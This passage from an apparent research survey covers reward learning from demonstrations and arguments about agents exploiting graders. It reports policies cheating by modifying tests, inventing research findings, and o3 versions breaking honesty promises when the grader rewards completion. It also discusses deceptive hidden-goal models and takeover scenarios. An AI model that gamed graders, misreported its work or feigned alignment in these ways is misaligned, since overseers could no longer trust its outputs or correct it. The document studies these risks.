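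If the discriminator is given only whether an output changed the test, the best classifier depends, as with GAIL, only on how often demonstrations and policy outputs do so. If 10% of demonstrations and 90% of the policy's passing outputs cheat, a cheating output scores 0.1/(0.1 + 0.9) = 0.1 and an honest one scores 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1) = 0.9, so training favours honest outputs. This fits the observed training run, where cheating briefly increased around step 30 and then disappeared.

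The same formula predicts that the pressure stops when the policy cheats 10% of the time, as often as the demonstrations do. The measured rate was 1%, so the real discriminator must have differed from the ideal one.

When Damani and colleagues added the two signals in this task instead of multiplying them, a cheating output kept its point for passing the test even after the discriminator had identified it, and performance was substantially worse. In bug fixing, adding and multiplying worked about equally well.

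Training was unstable mainly because of the text that the discriminator read. When given complete stories, it relied heavily on length. The policy's stories grew and shrank in large swings as the policy and discriminator adjusted to each other, and the judge's reward was lower than in the main experiment. Damani and colleagues therefore had another language model summarize the plot, style and tone of each story, and gave the discriminator only the summary. Refitting had solved PARED's length problem, but here it caused swings in length that stopped only when the discriminator could no longer see how long the stories were.

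### RAL: a larger judge as the only reward

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) removed the verifiable reward again and made the discriminator a separate model, which can be much larger than the policy. In this method, called RAL, the discriminator receives a question and one answer, but not the policy's reasoning, and outputs a single token, A for a reference answer or B for a generated one. The probability of A is the reward. If the discriminator becomes too accurate, training skips some of its updates so that the policy's answers still have a chance of passing as reference answers.

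Bou and colleagues used three tasks with known answers and reserved those answers for evaluation. The policy had to multiply four-digit numbers, solve Countdown-Code, or work out a molecule's chemical formula from a text code for its structure. The table gives the share of correct answers, but the Countdown-Code scores also include a credit of 0.2 for each well-formed wrong answer.

| Task | SFT | Verifiable reward | RAL, judge as large as the policy | RAL, largest judge listed |
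|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 0.005 | 0.938 | 0.861 (0.6B) | 0.949 (4B) |
| Countdown-Code | 0.449 | 0.858 | 0.718 (1.7B) | 0.878 (32B) |
| Chemical formula | 0.945 | 0.679 | 0.773 (8B) | 0.816 (32B) |

With a large judge, RAL matched the verifiable reward on the first two tasks and beat it on the third, chemistry. The advantage may come from partial credit. If all eight of the policy's attempts at a problem are wrong, a reward of 0 or 1 gives GRPO no differences to learn from, but the judge can still score near misses higher. SFT did best on chemistry but failed at multiplication, where the model had to answer without reasoning first.

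The match is less impressive because RAL trained for longer than the runs on verifiable rewards, and its judge's prompt contained information that the examples could not provide. For Countdown-Code, the prompt stated the rules of a valid solution and whether the policy had modified the test. For multiplication, it described the reference as the exact product. Because the prompts supplied these rules, the judge only had to learn to apply them.

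Another experiment compared RAL with a frozen judge. The policy was instructed to write a plausible research abstract, and all the references were biomedical. The frozen judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, received a real abstract with each generated one, plus the information that the real ones were biomedical. The policy's reward rose steadily, but by the end 125 of 128 abstracts were about microplastics in Pacific oysters. With a 14B judge that trained alongside the policy, nearly all abstracts became biomedical and their variety recovered after an early fall. A judge that keeps training would learn to reject such repetitive abstracts, but freezing may not be the only cause of the difference, because Haiku was also a different model with a different prompt and had never been trained on the references.

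In RAL's experiments with abstracts, the policy's reward and the judge's accuracy followed a sawtooth pattern, as the policy produced outputs that the judge mistook for demonstrations and the judge then learned to detect them. For the hardest task, writing grant abstracts, Bou and colleagues also trained the judge on older samples and scored answers with a running average of its weights, but its accuracy on new samples still fell and recovered repeatedly.

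### Learning style instead of quality

A discriminator learns whatever separates the demonstrations from the policy's output, and quality may be only a small part of that difference. In the bug-fixing task, Damani and colleagues also trained a policy on the discriminator alone. That policy's edits were as small as a human programmer's, but it fixed no more bugs than before. Recognizing a correct edit requires working out what the program does, which is harder than seeing that an edit is small.

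Wiliński and colleagues found a similar effect in a preliminary test. Their classifier separated GPT-5.1's demonstrations from answers by a smaller OpenAI model with an AUC of 0.875. When GPT-5.1 wrote both sets, one with the instructions for the intended audience and one without, the AUC fell to 0.676, so much of the original separation seems to reflect which model wrote the answer. When they used the classifier to pick the best of 16 answers by the smaller model, its choice beat a random one only 58.2% of the time.

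Bou and colleagues' grant abstracts are a harder case because the imitation succeeded. The policy had to write the abstract of a proposal to the US National Institutes of Health from its title alone. Biomedical researchers and doctoral students then tried to tell the generated abstract from a real one. They chose wrongly 55% of the time for RAL, compared with 44% for the untrained policy and 37% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Guessing would give 50%. Later in training, the abstracts cited preliminary findings and built hypotheses on them, as real ones do. The policy must have invented those findings, since it had only the title. The judge rewarded abstracts for looking like the product of research but could not check whether any research existed.

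*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), proposes a remedy for tasks with a final answer. Instead of labelling all expert reasoning as positive and all of the policy's reasoning as negative, the method sorts both by whether they are likely to be right:

- The positive examples are the expert's reasoning and any reasoning by the policy that reaches the expert's answer.
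- The negative examples are the policy's reasoning that reaches a different answer and corrupted copies of the expert's reasoning.

For arithmetic problems, a program corrupts the expert's text by flipping a plus or minus sign, changing a number, or swapping the final answer with an intermediate result. For medical and science questions, a language model writes plausible reasoning that leads to a wrong option. Both classes now contain text in the expert's style and text in the policy's style, so style alone can't separate them.

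Fanconi and colleagues tested each part on school arithmetic with Qwen2.5-3B. The last column shows how much accuracy improved when they used the learned reward to pick the best of several answers.

| Training examples for the discriminator | Accuracy | Gain from picking the best answer |
|---|---|---|
| Expert against policy | 31% | +4 points |
| Sorted by agreement with the expert's answer | 56% | +8 points |
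| Also with changed numbers | 58% | +10 points |
| Also with swapped answers | 56% | +15 points |
| Also with flipped signs | 56% | +18 points |

Sorting by answer produced almost all of the improvement in the policy. The corrupted copies instead made the reward much better at choosing between finished answers. With both changes, the reward's correlation with correctness rose from 0.18 to 0.54. The corrupted copies also reduced the reward's correlation with correct formatting from 0.28 to 0.11.

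However, agreement with a known answer is close to a verifiable reward, and using a verifiable reward directly worked better. Across three models and three sets of questions, the learned reward beat SFT in seven of nine cases, but reinforcement learning on an answer check beat the learned reward in all nine. These counts use the best of three versions of the learned reward, which differed in how often they scored the reasoning. The version that scored every token was the least stable. On arithmetic with Qwen2.5-7B, training with it gave 38.4% accuracy, compared with 85.8% for the version that gave one score at the end and 70.1% for SFT. On harder science questions, the learned reward sometimes kept rising while accuracy did not.

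The remedy is also difficult to extend to open-ended writing. If a program flips a sign in a calculation, the result is almost certainly wrong. To corrupt a poem or a grant abstract, developers would first have to decide what makes one bad, which is the judgement they hoped to learn from the demonstrations.

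## The argument about much stronger optimizers

Most of the policies described so far found their exploits by chance. A more capable agent could work out what the score rewards and deliberately look for errors in it. Some AI safety researchers argue that any learned score would probably contain errors that such an agent could find and exploit.

### Agents that seek high grades

Suppose an AI agent has to plan the clean-up of a polluted river. A grader, which could be a reward model or a panel of experts, grades each plan by predicting how clean the river will become. One possible agent chooses the plan it expects to make the river cleanest, while another chooses the plan it expects to get the highest grade. The two make similar plans as long as neither can outwit the grader. Once they can outwit it, the grade-seeking agent will choose a misleading plan whenever that plan would get a higher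 grade than the best honest one.

The danger grows with the size of the search. With 10 options at each of 20 steps, there are 10²⁰ possible plans. Suppose one plan in a trillion gets a perfect grade it doesn't deserve. An agent that considers 1,000 random plans has about a one-in-a-billion chance of finding one, while a search through all 10²⁰ plans would find 100 million. A simpler goal, such as planting five flowers, doesn't remove the problem, because the errors come from how the grader judges strange plans. The problem can also occur without the agent tampering with the grader, since even a fixed mathematical function can score some inputs wrongly.

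The argument is about what a trained agent aims for, so it doesn't apply to every use of a score in training. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring behaviour more common, but the resulting policy could aim for the intended outcome, such as clean rivers, follow habits that happened to score well, or aim for high grades. Only the policy that aims for high grades has a motive to search for the grader's errors.

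### Whether a direct goal is safer

Critics of the argument ask what developers should do instead. Training an agent to care about the river can also go wrong. If training sometimes rewarded water that only looked clean, the agent might learn to value clear water and, without fooling any grader, pursue it with chemicals that kill the fish.

Defenders answer that an agent that cares about the river has no reason to trick its own judgement, because a trick would leave the river dirty. It can still make mistakes, but it tries to avoid them. Its goal doesn't have to be perfect either, since two engineers who weigh fish and drinking water differently could both clean the river well. Developers who successfully train a grade-seeking agent still have to build a grader that the agent can't fool.

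The critics reply that two small errors can do less harm than one large one. They add that a grader needs to withstand only the plans its agent can find. People can correct the grader during training, have it reject plans it can't assess, or limit the agent to a few simple actions. The defenders accept that a small set of actions makes the problem manageable, but they expect a capable agent with a wide choice of actions to find the grader's errors faster than people can correct them.

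They also disagree about planning. The defenders say that sensible agents, like people, consider only a few plans and avoid lines of thought likely to mislead them. The critics reply that this depends on where those few plans come from, and that people still talk themselves into harmful ideologies. Some add that planning is too useful for developers to give up, so someone has to find a way to make it safe.

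The defenders make a good case that a correctly learned goal is safer than a correctly learned desire for high grades, but they don't show that training is more likely to produce the goal than the desire.

### How easily an attacker can beat a stronger system

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, describes evidence that a grader may be unsafe even if it is more capable than the agent. FAR.AI researchers trained an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays far better than any human. The adversary needed less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won 97% of games against a superhuman version. Letting KataGo look further ahead made it harder to beat, but an adversary still won 76% of games when KataGo searched 10 million positions, far more than the roughly 2,000 at which it is already strongly superhuman.

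Go programs train specifically to withstand opponents, so one might expect them to be harder to exploit than a reward model. But the adversary could practise against KataGo, which made its task easier than that of an agent with only one chance to mislead an unfamiliar grader. Reinforcement learning against a reward model also provides this kind of practice.

FAR.AI also rated several approaches to alignment by how likely the main AI system is to exploit the "helper" models used to train or check it. The ratings are subjective.

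| Approach | Ability to exploit | Incentive to exploit | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight (AI helps people judge AI) | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Repeated amplification of an imitator | High | Low | Medium |
| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Learned rewards and imitation are rated the same for ability, so they differ in risk only because of incentive. With a learned reward, fooling the helper improves the system's training score. With imitation, the system is trained to match recorded data, and the closest equivalent of reward hacking is overfitting, which FAR.AI considers relatively benign.

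The disadvantage of imitation is that it "maxes out at around human performance." Amplification is meant to exceed this limit by letting an imitator pass parts of a question to copies of itself. Training doesn't reward the imitator for asking questions that its copies will get wrong. But the imitator may represent its own weaknesses accurately, and one bad answer could spread through the rest of the calculation.

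FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve the robustness problem before AI transforms society, 45% that they would solve it afterwards, and 35% that they never would. Solving it meant only that attackers could not in practice exploit AI systems to cause a catastrophe.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that advanced imitation learners would probably not cause human extinction. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept extinction if they did. A system that took control and let everyone die would therefore be a very poor imitation of a human, and training pushes an advanced imitator to imitate humans well.

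This is a strong starting point, but a low average error doesn't exclude rare departures. If an imitator behaves unlike a human on one token in a million, its loss rises by at most about 0.000001 per token. Jelassi and colleagues' models had losses of 0.2 or more on code, so the increase would be too small to notice. The argument also concerns how one human behaves, and doesn't cover what a million fast copies of an imitator could do together. But random departures are unlikely to add up to a takeover. To object convincingly, a critic has to explain why the departures would serve a harmful goal, and Cohen and Hutter answer six attempts to do this.

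Two of the attempts come from the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In one, he argues that to predict people accurately, an imitator needs a component that decides what to think about. Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more resources, so this component might try to take control of the world to improve its predictions.

Cohen and Hutter reply that the component's choices have only ever affected the calculation in which it operates. The simplest model that fits its data ends when the prediction is complete. Predicting effects on the outside world would require a more complicated model of how its choices change a particular computer on Earth. This argument works well for a component whose only data are the results of its own choices, but it is less certain for a language model trained on detailed descriptions of AI systems and the computers that run them.

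Yudkowsky's other argument is that an imitator of human planners must itself be able to plan. To predict a manager's next email, for example, it may have to work out how the manager intends to build a factory. Cohen and Hutter answer that calculating a plan doesn't carry it out. This rebuts the claim that simulated planning is dangerous by itself. If developers let the imitator send emails, its plans will have real effects, but a good imitator would still make the kind of plans that people make.

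**Messages from simulated beings.** Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, raised a stranger scenario, which he considers possible but not likely. A very powerful predictor might consider the hypothesis that its data come from intelligent beings in another world. Those beings would match the past data and then insert well-timed mistakes to influence our world.

To match the data, the beings would have to choose our world by luck from many they could influence. Cohen and Hutter argue that a predictor should prefer a simpler hypothesis, in which the data come from the same selection of worlds but no beings are involved. This seems right if the selection is easy to describe directly, but it is less clear which hypothesis is simpler if the shortest description is "whatever such beings would choose". Either way, the objection depends on a predictor that searches through hypotheses about whole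 universes, which is far from how SFT works.

**Hidden goals.** Hubinger and colleagues describe a model that has its own goal, behaves well during training so that training won't change that goal, and pursues it after deployment. Their examples involve reinforcement learning, but Cohen and Hutter consider a version in which the model pretends to be a good imitator.

They give two replies. The first is that the hidden agent would need to believe it will still exist after the next training update, and imitation gives it no reason to believe this. The second is that the agent would be useless during training, because another part of the network has to work out what a human would do and the agent only approves the result. Training should therefore replace the agent with something simpler or use its parameters for something more useful.

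The second reply is most convincing if the agent and the imitator are separate parts of the network. If the same parts do both jobs, training favors preserving them. Cohen and Hutter say theirs is "not a knockdown argument." This objection remains the most serious of the six.

The last two objections are easier to answer. David Krueger suggested that "achieve this goal in the best way" may be a simpler rule than "achieve it as a human would", so an imitator could learn the first rule instead of the second. But people never pursue their goals by first taking over the world, so a model that predicted this behavior would fit the data badly. Gwern Branwen imagined an imitator that acts as if it were continuing a story about a superintelligent AI. Cohen and Hutter reply that a human author couldn't write a plan that would really take over the world, so an accurate imitation of the author couldn't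 either. Imitating a fictional villain could still cause harm, but only the kind a human could plan.

The safety case covers systems trained only by imitation. Many language models go through reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), so an argument about the imitation stage doesn't establish that the final model is safe.

### Whether a distance is also a grader

SFT never scores the policy's own texts, so it avoids the search for high grades. Using a distance as a reward removes this protection. When reinforcement learning rewards similar embeddings, the network that produces them is a grader, and by FAR.AI's reasoning the policy would have a high incentive to exploit it. The same applies to GAIL and optimal transport. The robot that left the basketball behind found a flaw in its transport reward without deliberately searching for one.

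One advantage of a distance over an unlimited learned reward is that no exploit can score higher than a copy of the exemplar. Suppose the starting policy is a million times more likely to write a good answer than an exploit, and training uses a KL penalty of strength 0.1. If a reward model scores the exploit 2 points above the good answer, the best policy under the penalty multiplies the exploit's relative probability by e²⁰, or about 485 million, which makes the exploit about 485 times as likely as the good answer. If training uses a distance instead, and both answers have a distance of zero, the ratio stays at a million to one in favor of the good answer.

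This protection depends on the penalty and on good answers reaching the maximum score. It doesn't apply to an agent that picks any top-scoring plan. In the river example, a copy of the reference plan would tie with 100 million bad plans. The policy also doesn't have access to the reference when it answers, so its honest answers will usually differ from the reference. If honest answers score 0.8 and an exploit scores 1, weakening the penalty to 0.01 again multiplies the exploit's relative probability by e²⁰.

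The other advantage is that a single stock answer can't be close to very different references. If two references are 1 unit apart, any text must be at least 0.5 from one of them, because its distances to the two must add up to at least 1. BLEURT gave the same German hotel review a high score against every reference, which a true distance would not have done. An exploit has to be adapted to each prompt, which requires predicting the features of that prompt's reference. This can take much of the knowledge needed for an honest answer, though not all of it if the features capture topic and style but not whether the answer is true.

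The argument therefore still applies when an agent directly optimizes a distance to demonstrations, though the distance makes some exploits harder. It also helps little with tasks that no human can demonstrate, where developers would most want an agent more capable than people.

### Evidence from trained models

The argument about graders applies only if training produces agents that take their grades into account. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI tested this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026). They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about what a grader rewards influence its behaviour. Reward-seeking is hard to observe because a reward-seeking model and one that follows its developers' intentions act alike whenever the grader rewards what the developers want.

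The researchers therefore changed the models' beliefs:

1. They wrote two sets of synthetic documents. In one, the grader rewards completing the task and OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other, the preferences are reversed.
2. They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model on each set.
3. They gave both copies the same task and compared their behaviour.

Stating the grader's preference in the prompt would have been easier, but a capable model might not believe the statement, or might recognize that it is being tested and choose whatever it thinks the evaluators want.

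In one task, the model had to choose between keeping an honesty promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish its work. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from early and late in a reinforcement-learning run that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
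|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's 87% was close to its rate before the documents. Both sets of documents lowered the early version's rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they drew attention to honesty in general. The difference between the two sets is therefore more informative than either rate.

Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding preferences, such as double quotation marks. On average across 14 coding evaluations, the model sided with the grader more as training continued, though the trend varied between evaluations. When the documents described a disagreement that didn't involve a grader, their effect changed comparatively little over training. This makes it less likely that the trend arose only because later versions of the model absorbed the documents better.

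Training on reward hacking had an even larger effect. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, and 86 points in a version of it trained to cheat on tests.

These results support one premise of the argument, that reinforcement learning can produce models that follow a grader against their developers' wishes. They don't show that the models search for a grader's errors. The documents described the grader's preferences, so the models didn't need to discover a flaw. The o3 results come from a single run without safety training and may not apply to the finished product.

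*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to suggest a possible reason for the trend. More diverse training may favour reasoning about reward over behaviours that earn reward without such reasoning. Suppose a model practises 100 tasks 50 times each. Training can reinforce a trick that works on only one task at most 50 times, but it can reinforce the habit of working out what the grader rewards up to 5,000 times. In the toy model, enough diversity lets reward-seeking dominate even if it is very rare at the start. This explanation is a hypothesis, and the calculation doesn't show how much diversity a real model would need.

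Neither the o3 experiment nor this explanation depends on the reward being a learned scalar. The documents about honesty describe a grader for verifiable rewards, but a habit of working out what the grader rewards could also raise the score when the reward is similarity to a reference. The model might try to predict what a human expert would write, which is close to the intended behaviour, or it might search for words that bring its answer's embedding closest to the expert's. Researchers could test this by training three copies of one model, one by SFT, one on embedding similarity and one on a reward model, then giving all three the same contrasting documents.
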